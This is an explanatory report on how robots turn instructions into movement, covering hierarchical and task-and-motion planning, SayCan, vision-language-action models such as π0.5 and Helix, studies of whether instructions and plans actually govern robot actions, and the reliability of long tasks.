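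In *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, Bacchus and Yang call the property a strong requirement that is "not often met in practice", and they model what happens without it. In their model, each plan has B possible refinements at the next level, and the planner can refine each of these further with probability p. The chance that all B are dead ends is therefore (1 − p)^B. With ten refinements, this chance is about 0.1% if p = 0.5 and 35% if p = 0.1. In the second case, the chance of getting stuck within two levels is 51%. In their experiments, abstract planning made the search more efficient only when the planner could refine most abstract plans, and sometimes slowed it down.

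Physical settings often lack the property because the symbols leave out geometry. "The cup is on the counter" is true whether the cup is in front of or behind the jug. *Using VLM Reasoning to Constrain Task and Motion Planning* (Yan, Mengdibayev and colleagues, 2025) gives a packing problem in which the symbolic description doesn't include the container's volume. The obvious plan is to put every item directly on the container's floor, but a single slab covers the whole floor, leaving no room there for the other items.

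A designer could add the missing facts by hand. The planning description in *Prime the search* (2025), for example, includes a fact for one object blocking the robot from picking up another. But whether the jug blocks the cup depends on the grasp, the arm and where the robot is standing, so someone has to work out the geometry to know whether the fact is true. *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space* (2026) argues that putting such reasoning into the symbols isn't always possible or convenient. In one of its tests, a robot had to see the coloured side of a block, which it could only do by picking the block up. The symbols didn't include this requirement, so most candidate plans skipped the grasp and failed. With enough search, the planner still found a plan as good as the one it found with more careful symbols.

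Some planners avoid the problem by sampling grasps and paths first and building the plan only from those that work. Yan and colleagues object that much of this effort goes into grasps the plan never uses, and that the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of objects. Other planners make the symbolic plan first and add a constraint after each failure, as the tea robot did with the jug.

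Yan and colleagues try to anticipate the failures. They give a vision-language model, a network that takes both images and text, a picture of the scene and the symbolic description. The model writes constraints for an ordinary planner, such as a rule against reaching for a block when another block is in front of it. In a simulated shelf task, it wrote its constraints after seeing one problem with three blocks. The same constraints worked for all 30 test problems, which had up to eight blocks, and no plan failed at the motion stage. The comparison planners, which learned only from failures, often went through as many as ten plans before succeeding on the larger problems. In a cooking task with two arms, the first constraints weren't enough. The method solved every problem when the model could revise them after failures, but without revisions it solved none with more than two ingredients.

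The reported planning times don't include the wait for the model to respond. In a separate comparison on the shelf task, that wait averaged between 6 seconds and 4 minutes per request, depending on the model. All the tests were in simulation, where the planner received the exact position and size of every object.

### Plans that compete with reactions

Even a feasible plan takes time to carry out, and the resident may call out to the robot while it is on its way. In most designs that combine planning with fast reactions, a sequencer switches the chosen behaviour fully on. Ulam and Arkin describe a gentler arrangement, the *intentional bus*, in *Biasing Behavioral Activation with Intent*. They tested it on QRIO, Sony's humanoid entertainment robot.

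Each of QRIO's behaviours, such as greeting someone or kicking a ball, has an activation level. The level depends on internal drives, such as a drive to interact, and on what the robot perceives. The behaviour with the highest level runs, and others can run alongside it if they use different parts of the body. An HTN planner supplies the deliberate plan, but the plan doesn't start any behaviour directly. For each step, the intentional bus adds a bias b to the activation of the behaviour that the step needs:

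b = m × (sum of all activation levels) / 100

The number m is the priority of the step. If m is above 100, the bias is larger than all the activation levels combined, so the planned behaviour is certain to run. If m is between 0 and 100, the bias makes the behaviour more likely to run. If m is below 0, the bias holds the behaviour back, for example when someone has asked the robot to be quiet during a film. The bus recalculates the bias whenever the activation levels change.

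Suppose that, before any bias, approaching the ball has an activation of 5, greeting has 60 and everything else adds up to 5, for a sum of 70. With m = 101, approaching gets a bias of 70.7, which raises it to 75.7, and it wins. With m = 75, the bias is 52.5, which raises approaching only to 57.5, so greeting wins.

Ulam and Arkin gave QRIO a plan to find a pink ball, approach it and kick it. As QRIO approached the ball, an operator called out and showed it a green ball, which triggered its greeting behaviour. With m = 101, QRIO ignored the operator and kicked the pink ball. With m = 75, it stopped, waved and sat down for a moment, then got up and finished the plan. These two demonstrations show that the mechanism can work, but not how reliable it is or whether people find the result natural.

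The value of m represents how much a greeting matters compared with the current task. In QRIO, the priorities came from stored numbers for the user's and the robot's preferences, and Ulam and Arkin left learning them to future work. A moderate m seems right for a tea robot, since a good companion would answer when the resident calls. The greeting would also need to change, because QRIO's would make the robot wave and sit down while holding a full cup.

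### A goal that is either true or false

A planner has to be able to test whether it has reached the goal. In the methods that Garrett and colleagues survey, the goal is a set of requirements on the final positions of the robot and the objects, plus facts such as whether a dish is cooked. These methods also assume that actions have predictable results and that the robot knows the complete state of the world, and planning is much harder without these assumptions. If the goal is to put tea within a resident's reach, a designer can write a suitable test, perhaps that the cup is less than 40 cm from the resident's hand. HTNs don't need a final state, but their constraints are also true or false, so a robot needs a test for pauses to follow a recipe that includes "wait for a pause".

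A designer could add a fact called "the resident has company" and an action called "chat" that makes it true. The planner would then find a short plan to go to the lounge and chat. But the only evidence that chatting provides company would be the designer's list of effects. EvoPlan, for example, records an action's listed effects once the robot has been sent along its route, without confirming that the skill produces them. A tea robot built this way would record that the resident has company after its first remark, even if she had asked it to leave her alone.

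## How do trained robot models turn an instruction into movement?

A classical planner relies on lists of preconditions and effects that a designer has to write. Since 2022, researchers have passed more and more of this work to neural networks trained on text, images and recordings of robots. Early systems still chose from a fixed list of skills, but newer ones turn a camera image and a sentence into joint positions, sometimes with no intermediate step that a person could read.

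### Choosing a skill that is useful and possible

Suppose the resident tells the robot, "I'm thirsty." The sentence names no object or action. A language model can suggest some because it learned from plenty of text about thirsty people, but it has no information about this kitchen. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a spilled drink, for which a language model may recommend a vacuum cleaner to a robot that doesn't have one.

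Their system, SayCan, starts from a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". The language model doesn't write a plan freely. It gives each description ℓ a probability p(ℓ | i) of being the right next step for the instruction i. A second network, the *value function*, uses the camera image to estimate p(c | s, ℓ), the probability that the robot would complete the skill from the present state s. In training, an attempt earned 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, so the average reward that this network learned to predict is also the chance of success. The robot runs the skill with the largest product:

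score(ℓ) = p(c | s, ℓ) × p(ℓ | i)

Multiplying the two makes sense if a skill that fails brings the robot no closer to carrying out the instruction.

In an invented example, the language model gives fetching tea a probability of 0.6 and fetching water 0.3. The only clean cup of tea is behind the jug, so the value function gives the robot a 0.1 chance of getting it, against 0.9 for the water. Tea scores 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and water scores 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the robot fetches water. If someone moves the jug and the chance of getting the tea rises to 0.9, tea scores 0.54 and the robot fetches it instead. After each skill, the program adds the skill's description to the text and scores the whole list again, until "done" scores highest.

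Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions using PaLM, a Google language model. In the mock kitchen where the robot had learned its skills, SayCan chose a correct sequence for 84% of the instructions and carried out 74%. In a real office kitchen, it chose correctly for 81% and carried out 60%. When the researchers removed the value function, the share of correct sequences in the mock kitchen fell from 84% to 67%. The drop was largest, from 64% to 18%, for instructions whose next step depended on what the robot had already done, such as putting a can on the counter when it might already be holding the can.

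The language model caused 65% of the errors. It often ended a task after the robot had fetched only one of two things. It also had trouble with requests like "a snack that isn't an apple", but did better on these when it wrote a short explanation before scoring the skills.

A conversation in the lounge would affect neither score. The language model's score depends on the instruction and the steps so far, not on what is happening in the room. The value function uses observations of the room, but it predicts only whether the skill will succeed, and a robot can put a cup down just as well while someone is talking. SayCan would wait for a pause in the conversation only if the instruction mentioned one and its list of skills included waiting.

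Two changes have made this design largely obsolete. Planners now often use vision-language models, so the network that estimates which actions are useful can also use images of the scene. A single network can also now replace the list of separate skills. When Ahn and colleagues gave whole instructions directly to the network that ran their skills, it failed on all 101. Later networks, trained on web images and text as well as robot data, did much better.

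### From a camera image to one second of motion

A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. *π0.5*, by Black, Brown and colleagues, describes a VLA that the robotics company Physical Intelligence released in April 2025. The model controls a wheeled robot with two arms and was designed to work in homes that were not in its training data.

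The largest part is the *backbone*, a vision-language model with over two billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It receives the instruction, the camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, and first produces a *subtask* in words. Given "clean the bedroom", it might produce "pick up the pillow". The *action expert*, a smaller network with 300 million parameters, then generates the motion. Black and colleagues write the two stages as

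π(a, ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, ℓ̂) × π(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ)

where o is what the robot observes, ℓ the instruction, ℓ̂ the subtask and a the actions. The first factor on the right doesn't contain ℓ, so the actions depend on the original instruction only through the subtask. Suppose the resident says, "Bring my tea, but don't disturb my visitor." If the backbone produces "put the cup on the table", the second half of her request is gone before the arm moves. A longer subtask could preserve it, but the model learned to write subtasks from human labels, which were mostly about as long as "pick up the plate". Black and colleagues acknowledge that the model handles only relatively simple prompts and that its training data sets this limit.

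The action expert outputs a *chunk* of 50 commands, which covers one second of movement. Each command has 18 or 19 numbers, including target positions for the arms and speeds for the wheels. Simple controllers then drive the joints towards the targets. No other component plans a path or checks for collisions, which take up much of a task and motion planner's computing time, so the robot avoids the jug on the counter only as well as it learned to in training.

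### Flow matching

The action expert produces those 900 numbers by *flow matching*, which gradually turns random noise into a plausible motion. In training, a program takes a chunk a from a human demonstration and a chunk ω of random numbers, and mixes them:

a_τ = τa + (1 − τ)ω

The mixture is pure noise at τ = 0 and the demonstrated motion at τ = 1. The action expert receives the mixture, τ, the images and the subtask, and predicts ω − a, the noise minus the demonstrated motion. Training reduces the squared error of this prediction.

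For a single number in the chunk, suppose the demonstrated value is 0.8 and the noise is −0.4. At τ = 0.25, the mixture is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and the correct prediction is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. When the robot is working, there is no demonstration, so it starts from noise alone. At each of ten steps, the expert predicts the difference and the program subtracts a tenth of it from the current number. If the expert predicted −1.2 every time, the number would rise by 0.12 per step, from −0.4 to 0.8.

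Training a network to output the motion directly would be simpler, but it can fail when people do the same thing in different ways. If half the demonstrators reached round the left side of the jug and half round the right, the motion with the smallest average squared error would go through the middle and hit the jug. With flow matching, the first steps may also head for the middle, but once the partly formed motion leans left, the left-side demonstrations become the more likely match and later predictions pull it further left. Different noise can therefore lead to different motions, each close to something a person did.

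Training a VLA this way from the start is slow. Black and colleagues first converted the actions into *tokens*, units from a fixed vocabulary like those a language model uses for text, which made learning faster. But generating tokens one at a time is too slow for a moving robot, so they added the action expert in a second stage. During training, they hid the action tokens from the expert so that it couldn't copy the answer from them.

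### What each kind of training data contributed

Physical Intelligence had about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots doing housework in about 100 homes. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including recordings of stationary robot arms in other homes and various robots in laboratories, and web images with captions, questions or labelled objects.

To find out what these sources contributed, Black and colleagues trained versions of the model without some of them. In two unfamiliar kitchens, they put five objects in front of the robot and told it to move one of them into a drawer or a sink. The requested object was always further away than the others, so that a robot that ignored the instruction would choose correctly only about 20% of the time. The familiar objects were new examples of kinds that appeared in the training data, such as scissors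 and bowls. The unfamiliar ones were a funnel, a pill bottle, two kinds of lighter and a pair of safety goggles. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), the company's announcement, gives the results:

| Training data | Familiar: chose the right object | Familiar: put it in the right place | Unfamiliar: chose the right object | Unfamiliar: put it in the right place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 86% | 83% | 94% | 94% |
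| Without web data | 86% | 82% | 80% | 74% |
| Without laboratory robots | 74% | 67% | 67% | 49% |
| Without fixed arms in homes | 66% | 57% | 33% | 31% |

The web data made almost no difference for familiar objects, but without it the robot chose the right unfamiliar object 14 percentage points less often, as one would expect if captions and labelled pictures taught the model what a funnel looks like. More surprisingly, the recordings of fixed arms mattered even more for choosing the object. Without them, the robot chose the right unfamiliar object only 33% of the time, not far above the 20% for ignoring the instruction. When it chose correctly, it almost always finished the job (31 out of 33). By contrast, the version without laboratory recordings failed to put away about a quarter of the unfamiliar objects it had correctly chosen, so it had also lost some of its ability to handle them.

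The full model did better with unfamiliar objects than with familiar ones, probably because the two tests differed. The unfamiliar test used five objects and a drawer, while the familiar one used ten objects and included a sink. Comparing versions within a column is therefore safer than comparing the columns.

### Slow reasoning and fast control

A large network takes time to process an image, but a hand closing on a cup needs new commands many times a second. π0.5 deals with this by predicting subtasks less often than motions and by producing a second of motion at a time. Other designs use separate networks that run at different speeds, much as earlier robots had a deliberator and a controller.

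Figure's *Helix* describes such a design for the company's humanoid robots. *System 2*, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, runs seven to nine times a second. *System 1*, with 80 million parameters, runs 200 times a second and controls the upper body. System 2 passes System 1 a *latent vector*, a list of numbers that encodes the information System 1 uses from the scene and the instruction. When System 2 runs eight times a second, System 1 issues 25 commands for every new vector. System 1 also receives the camera images directly, so it can react to a moving cup before the next vector arrives.

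Figure trained the two networks together, so errors in System 1's movements also changed the vectors that System 2 produced. During training, System 1 received vectors based on slightly older images, to match the delay on a real robot. To label the roughly 500 hours of recordings, Figure used another model to generate an instruction that someone might have given the robot in each clip. This takes little human work, but the instructions are based only on visible actions. For a clip of a robot standing still until two people stopped talking, the model could just as easily produce "stand by the sofa" as "wait for a pause".

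By February 2026, Figure had added a third layer, which its *Introducing Helix 02* calls *System 0*. This network keeps the robot balanced and turns System 1's joint targets into motor commands a thousand times a second. Figure trained it in simulation on over 1,000 hours of recorded human motion, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Figure demonstrated the whole system in a four-minute video of a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher in 61 separate actions. The video shows that the robot can do this, but not how often it succeeds. When Figure presented the robot that Helix 02 runs on, The Decoder noted that all the demonstrations so far had come from the company itself.

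Google DeepMind divides the work differently, between a VLA called Gemini Robotics 2 and a separate vision-language model called Gemini Robotics ER 2 (for "embodied reasoning"), both released in July 2026. According to Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026), ER 2 monitors the room, handles conversation, plans the steps and tracks progress, while the VLA moves the body. The model's technical summary, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), lists text as ER 2's only output. A developer registers a VLA or a navigation program as a *tool*, and ER 2 outputs a text request for that tool when it is needed.

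| Part | Receives | Outputs | Times per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix, System 2 | Camera images, wrist and finger positions, instruction | One latent vector | 7–9 |
| Helix, System 1 | The same images and positions, plus the vector | Targets for wrists, fingers, torso and head | 200 |
| Helix 02, System 2 | The scene and the instruction | A sequence of latent vectors | Not given |
| Helix 02, System 1 | Head and palm cameras, touch sensors, body position, vectors | Joint targets for the whole body | 200 |
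| Helix 02, System 0 | Joint positions, motion of the body, System 1's targets | Motor commands | 1,000 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | Text, images, video and sound | Text, including requests to tools | Not given |
| Gemini Robotics 2 | Images and instructions | Motor control | Not given |

Because ER 2 accepts sound, a tea robot that used it could at least detect that two people were talking, and it could respect a pause by delaying its request to put the cup down, though this would require good timing. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports a test in which the model had to find a particular moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. It scored 91.3%, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. In that time, a visitor who had paused for breath could be well into the next sentence. In another test, the model had to say which fifth of a task a robot had reached,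 and it was right 57.4% of the time.

The older methods are still useful below these networks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), which covers a smaller VLA that runs on the robot's own computer, recommends combining the VLA with an embodied reasoning model above it and conventional controllers below it. The controllers plan collision-free paths and manage balance and force.

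### What should pass from planner to executor?

In each of these designs, one part selects what the robot should do and another carries it out. The information the first part can pass to the second depends on the format they use.

ER 2, SayCan and π0.5 use words. People can read them, which makes it easier to find out why a robot did something odd. Words also let developers replace either part separately, and Hansen and Xu say that ER 2 can hand over to any lower-level VLA. *Waypoints*, which are positions for the robot or its hand to pass through, usually specify place more exactly than words do, and a person can check them on a map or camera image. But a waypoint beside the resident's chair doesn't include the reason for going there, and neither do the coordinates that the delivery robot's top layer sends down.

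A planner can also send coarse action tokens, each covering a range of movements. If the tokens divide a metre of reach into ten parts, one token can direct the hand to the ten centimetres that contain a handle, and the executor has to find the handle within them. In π0.5, action tokens help train the backbone, but the action expert never receives them. Continuous codes such as Helix's latent vectors can vary by any amount, so two ways of putting down a cup can have slightly different codes even if no one has words for the difference.

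The argument for continuous codes is that a sentence conveys little about movement. Ahn and colleagues proposed a library of 551 skills, and choosing one of 551 descriptions conveys about nine bits of information, or nine yes-or-no answers. π0.5's action expert has to produce at least 900 numbers for each second of motion. The executor can get missing details such as the position of a handle from its cameras, but problems arise when several movements fit both the sentence and the picture. For example, "Put the cup on the table" allows the robot to set the cup down silently or loudly. A planner could add "quietly", but it would need more words to specify how quietly, how close to the resident's hand and how fast to withdraw the arm, and the executor would need training examples for all of them.

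Figure made a related argument in 2026 against separate controllers for walking and handling objects. When a humanoid lifts something, its balance changes, and when it takes a step, what it can reach changes. A system that walks, stops, steadies itself and then reaches divides the movement where the body has no natural break, and Figure calls these handovers between walking and reaching slow and brittle. A planner that sends "walk to the table" followed by "put down the cup" can create the same breaks.

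The results for π0.5 give some support to both sides. Black and colleagues compared several ways of choosing subtasks while leaving the action expert unchanged. The full model did best, ahead of even a human expert choosing the subtasks. The second-best version had learned to predict subtasks in training but skipped this step when it ran and worked directly from the original instruction. Much of the benefit of the subtask words therefore came from training with them. GPT-4, a general language model from OpenAI, did worst, although it had a description of the task and a list of the most common subtasks to choose from. The executor had learned the words GPT-4 used, so GPT-4 probably chose them at the wrong moments for this robot. SayCan's value function had supplied information about which subtasks suited the robot at a given moment.

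Mistakes are harder to find when a model represents an intermediate step as a continuous code instead of words. A carer who reads "put the cup on the table" can object that the visitor is still talking, but could learn nothing from a vector that only the trained network can use. For a care robot, it may be worth accepting somewhat clumsier movement to keep a step that people can inspect, although readable words help only if the robot acts on them.

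### The interface problem

Philosophers have found a similar difficulty in human action. Stephen Butterfill and Corrado Sinigaglia, in *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action* (2014), begin with two kinds of mental state that guide what people do. An intention, such as the intention to pick up a cup, has a content that a person can put in a sentence and reason with. The brain uses a *motor representation* to prepare and control the movement itself. A motor representation also represents an outcome, such as grasping the cup, but its format differs from an intention's roughly as a map differs from written directions.

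For an action to succeed, the person's intention and motor representation have to specify the same outcome, and they do so far too reliably for this to be luck. Reasoning leads from one sentence-like thought to another, but it doesn't obviously lead from a thought to a motor representation. The *interface problem* is to explain how intentions and motor representations come to match.

Engineers can produce the mismatch by leaving out some of a model's training data. The version of π0.5 trained without data from fixed arms could usually put away an unfamiliar object once it had the right one. But when someone asked for a particular object, such as a pill bottle, it was more likely to make a mistake in choosing the object than in moving it.

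Butterfill and Sinigaglia's own answer is that some intentions refer to an action by pointing to it. The content of such an intention is something like "do that", where "that" means whatever outcome the motor representation specifies. The intention and the motor representation then can't specify different outcomes, because the intention gets its content from the motor representation. The difficulty is that the motor representation must already exist for the intention to point to it, and the original question was how the intention brings about the right one.

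Myrto Mylopoulos and Elisabeth Pacherie, in *Intentions and Motor Representations* (2017), propose an intermediate step between intention and movement. A person who has learned to grasp things has a *motor schema*, a stored outline of the movement that leaves details such as size and distance open. Learning also links this schema to a concept that the person can use in an intention, and perception fills in the details when the person acts. SayCan similarly pairs each description with a trained skill, and the camera image supplies the rest. Their account explains how intentions match movements for actions that a person has practised, but not how the link first forms.

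Daniel Burnston, in *Interface Problems in the Explanation of Action* (2017), doubts that an intention has to select a particular motor representation. On his view, the intention biases motor processes already under way, and those processes settle the details. QRIO's intentional bus worked in much the same way, by raising the activation of the behaviour the plan needed. Such an account still has to explain why an intention to pick up the cup favours movements towards the cup.

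Gabriele Ferretti and Silvano Zipoli Caiani argue in *Solving the Interface Problem Without Translation* (2019) that intentions about actions a person can perform are already partly in a motor format, so no translation is needed. Helix is the closest of these robots to that idea, because training shapes System 2's vectors by what System 1 needs to move. But a person also has to be able to combine an intention with other thoughts, such as that the visitor has brought bad news and the tea can wait. The more an intention resembles a motor command, the harder it is to explain how such a thought could change it.

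## Does the instruction really govern what the robot does?

When a robot fetches ketchup after someone asks for it, the request may have had little effect. The robot may fetch ketchup whenever it is in that kitchen. Asking for something else in the same kitchen would test this. In September and October 2026, two research teams published tests of this kind. One team changed the instruction and the other erased part of the robot's plan, and the robots mostly carried on as before.

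### Asking for milk instead of ketchup

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, used LIBERO-Object, a set of ten simulated scenes in which a robot arm puts groceries in a basket. Each scene has six possible targets, and the original instruction names one, as in "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket". The team changed only the target's name in the instruction, for example to "milk", and kept the scene and the robot's starting position the same. Every new target was visible, within reach and present in the training data.

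They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, and two *world-action models*, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict how the camera image will change. They then repeated the test on a real robot in six scenes, using only the two VLAs. A robot "went for" an object if it made a committed approach to it or tried to handle it.

| Setting | Model | Went for the new target | Completed the task with it | Went for the old target | Completed the task with it |
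|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

A robot that chose among the six objects at random would go for the new target about 17% of the time, so every model did worse than chance. An ordinary benchmark would not reveal this, because all four models succeeded in at least 98% of LIBERO-Object trials with the original instructions.

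The words did have some effect. In another test, Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, built from templates that can produce requests like "Find the invisible pizza and bring it to the volcano." π0.5's success at the original LIBERO-Object tasks fell from 98.2% to 64.9%, so the robot still put the usual item in the basket in about two-thirds of the trials.

The result was very different on LIBERO-Goal, where the tasks share one scene but differ in what the robot should do. Random sentences cut π0.5's success from 98.0% to 11.7%. This suggests that a robot learns to use the words when the scene alone doesn't determine the task.

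### What happens to the new word inside the network

Jiang and colleagues tested whether the name of the new target is lost somewhere in the network. They used *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained to recover a fact from a network's internal numbers. At each layer of π0.5 and GR00T that they examined, they averaged the numbers at the positions of the instruction's words and trained a probe to identify the named object from that average. The probes were almost always right, both before and after *fine-tuning*, the extra training that adapts a general model to particular tasks.

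This result rules out a complete loss of the word but shows little else. The probes read the positions where "milk" entered the network, and the information could stay there without ever affecting the arm.

The team also estimated how much each kind of input contributed to the motion. For π0.5, they attributed 26–28% of the total to the instruction in the LIBERO simulations and 9.7% on the real robot. For GR00T, the shares were 18–23% and 13.5%. A small share doesn't prove that the instruction had little influence, because one word can be enough to decide between two objects. The shares also don't match the behaviour very well. π0.5 went for the new target about equally often in simulation and on the real robot, even though the instruction's share was almost three times as large in simulation.

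Fine-tuning made a clearer difference. Before fine-tuning, π0.5's internal representations of the instructions clustered by target, so requests for milk had similar representations even in different scenes. Afterwards, the representations in the middle layers clustered mainly by scene. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the network still encodes the target, but this information doesn't reliably control the robot's actions. They call this a *grounding gap* and say they have not established its cause.

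The training data may explain it. If every demonstration in a scene ends with the ketchup in the basket, a network that uses only the scene will fit the data as well as one that also uses the noun. Physical Intelligence's own test of π0.5 is consistent with this, because the model became much worse at choosing the requested object when its training left out the recordings of fixed arms in many homes. Jiang and colleagues tested models fine-tuned on a much narrower set of scenes. One could test this explanation by fine-tuning a model on scenes in which demonstrators fetched each of the six objects in turn, then changing the instruction again.

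Staff at a care home might train a robot by demonstrating every afternoon how to bring a resident tea in the lounge. If she asked for water one day, the robot might well bring tea. A request not to disturb her visitor would be even less likely to change what it does, unless some demonstrations had shown it what to do differently.

### A plan that the robot hardly used

Some robots produce a plan that people can inspect before the robot moves. In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a plan affects the motion. They adapted π0.5 so that its backbone produces a series of waypoints, each with a target position for the arm, a command to open or close the gripper, and the number of time steps to reach it. The action expert then generates the motion for one waypoint at a time. It also has access to the camera images and the instruction.

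The team erased the plan's destinations by replacing each one with the arm's current position, in effect telling it to stay put. On LIBERO-Long, a set of longer simulated tasks, the success rate stayed at 91.0%. The team also compared how much different changes affected the motion, using as a baseline the effect of starting flow matching from different random noise. Erasing a destination had 0.6% of that effect, changing the camera image had 281%, and changing the instruction had 158%. The action expert had evidently learned to find its destination from the image and the instruction, because nothing in training forced it to use the one in the plan. A carer who approved this plan on a screen would have had almost no control over where the arm went.

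The plan also took a long time to produce, because the planner generated its numbers one by one. In simulation, each waypoint has eight numbers: six for the position, one for the gripper and one for the duration. A plan with seven waypoints takes 7 × 8 = 56 passes through the backbone, plus one to process the images and instruction. The real robot had two arms and 17 numbers per waypoint, so its plan took 7 × 17 + 1 = 120 passes. Planning took 1.09 seconds on average, and generating the motion brought the wait to 1.27 seconds. The arms then moved for about half a second before the next wait, so they spent 71% of the time waiting.

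Xie and colleagues reduced the delay by having the planner generate a whole waypoint in each pass, so seven waypoints take eight passes. Planning time fell to an eighth of a second, and the arms moved 66% of the time, up from 29%.

Making the action expert use the waypoints was harder. The team first fed the difference between the target and the current position into every layer of the network, and success fell to 15%. This difference nearly equals the sum of the movements the expert is supposed to generate. If the target is 10 cm to the right and five steps are left, the expert can match most demonstrations by moving 2 cm per step, without using the camera. The targets were exact in training because they came from the demonstrations. When the robot is working, they come from the planner and may be slightly wrong, and an expert that makes little use of the camera can't correct them.

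Their final method, *normalized goal modulation*, limits this shortcut by using the extra input only in the early stages of flow matching, when the motion is still mostly noise. The finer adjustments then have to depend on the images. In training, the team also added random errors to the targets and left them out 15% of the time.

| How the action expert receives the target | Change in motion when the target is erased (new noise = 100%) | Success with the plan intact | Success lost when targets are erased |
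|---|---|---|---|
| As one input among others | 0.6% | 91.0% | None |
| Also in every layer, without limits | 348% | 15% | 14 points |
| Also in every layer, with limits | 42.6% | 96.2% | 7.4 points |

Across all four LIBERO sets, the limited version raised the faster planner's average success from 95.85% to 98.45%. The real robot had to put a pepper and a banana into boxes, swap two peppers between plates, and place objects on a colour-matched shelf. It succeeded in 48 of 60 trials with the slow planner, 46 with the fast one, and 51 with the fast planner and the new method. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and Xie and colleagues trained each version only once. Reducing the delay may matter little when objects stay still, but a resident reaching for her cup can move quite far in 1.27 seconds.

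### When the body doesn't follow the command

A humanoid's movements can also differ from its policy's commands. In many humanoids, as with Helix 02, a separate controller moves the joints towards the policy's targets while keeping the robot balanced. In *HWAM*, Yang, Rong and colleagues (2026) call the difference between commanded and achieved motion the *action–execution gap*. For example, a policy may command the robot to move its trunk while extending its arm. If the controller changes the trunk movement to keep the robot from falling, the hand will also end up in a different place.

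Yang and colleagues measured the gap on OLI, a humanoid from their company, LimX Dynamics. Its joints were off from their commanded positions by 4.42° on average, compared with 0.65° for ALOHA, a pair of arms on a fixed base. The errors were still 2.89° and 0.40° when the commands were almost constant, so delay can't be the only cause. An error of 4.42° in the shoulder alone would shift a hand 60 cm from the joint by about 4.6 cm, enough to miss the handle of a cup. Some of this error may be harmless, though, because a person who steers the robot during a demonstration can aim a little high if the arm sags, and the policy can learn to do the same.

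HWAM predicts where the robot's joints will end up as well as what to command. In a task with plush toys, adding the joint prediction raised success from 55.0% to 73.3% when the model also learned how movements and changes in the image predict each other, but lowered it from 60.0% to 45.5% when the model used a simpler form of video prediction. Predicting the body's response is therefore not enough by itself. The full model sorted candy more reliably than π0.5 (70.6% versus 62.5%) but was hardly better at putting four objects in a basket (46.7% versus 45.0%).

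### Sixty-one steps in a row

Even rare failures become a problem in a long task. Figure's dishwasher video of January 2026 shows 61 actions, and Ngo (2026), in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*, quotes the company's claim that no humanoid had done a longer or more complex task autonomously. Suppose each step independently succeeds with probability p and the robot can't recover from a failure. The robot then completes all 61 steps with probability p⁶¹, which is about 0.29 when p = 0.98. To finish 90% of its runs, it would need p = 0.9^(1/61) ≈ 0.998, or about one failure in 580 steps.

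A robot that succeeded at 98% of steps would need only three or four attempts, on average, to produce a perfect run like the one in the video.

Real failures are often not independent. A robot might never fail on nine days out of ten, but on the tenth have a dirty camera and fail at a fifth of its steps. It would also succeed at 98% of steps on average, but it would finish about 90% of its runs.

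Recovery makes an even larger difference. Let r be the probability that the robot notices a failed step and puts it right. The effective success rate per step is then

p′ = p + (1 − p) × r

With p = 0.98 and r = 0.5, p′ is 0.99 and the robot finishes 54% of its runs. With r = 0.9, p′ is 0.998 and it finishes about 89%. So a robot that fails at one step in fifty can be fairly reliable over a long task if it corrects nine out of ten failures. Correcting failures takes extra time, and some failures, such as a broken cup, can't be undone.

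People can also take over when a robot fails. Amazon's Vulcan, a warehouse arm, calls for a person when it can't handle an item. The robotics company 1X plans to let owners of its home robot NEO schedule an expert to supervise unfamiliar tasks remotely, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

Recovery works only if someone or something detects the failure, and a robot that fetches ketchup when asked for milk gets no signal that anything is wrong. If it drops the ketchup, its recovery routine will pick it up again.

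### How often do robots succeed?

In *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed the best robots available in February 2026. They found high reliability mainly where companies can design the surroundings to suit the robot. Based on interviews with roboticists, they estimated that robots that pick items and unload boxes in warehouses are over 99% reliable. In an uncut, hour-long video, a Figure humanoid sorted packages at about a quarter of a worker's speed, with a claimed accuracy of 95%. Physical Intelligence's robots averaged about 52% on a set of difficult "Olympic" tasks, such as unlocking a door with a key. No robot had attempted to connect all the cables inside a PC case.

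Rivière and Denain considered folding laundry and tidying the household tasks closest to practical use, because robots had done both with new objects in unfamiliar homes. For most others, nobody had really tested whether a skill transferred to a new place. They recommended assuming that it doesn't until someone shows that it does.

Figure ran a larger test of transfer in September 2026, with a new model called Helix 2.5. Adcock (2026), the company's chief executive, announced that Figure had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and posted four hours of video of its robot working in them. The robot had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. Figure had collected no data in these homes, and the data it used to teach the robot these tasks did not include the toys, towels or bedding in the test.

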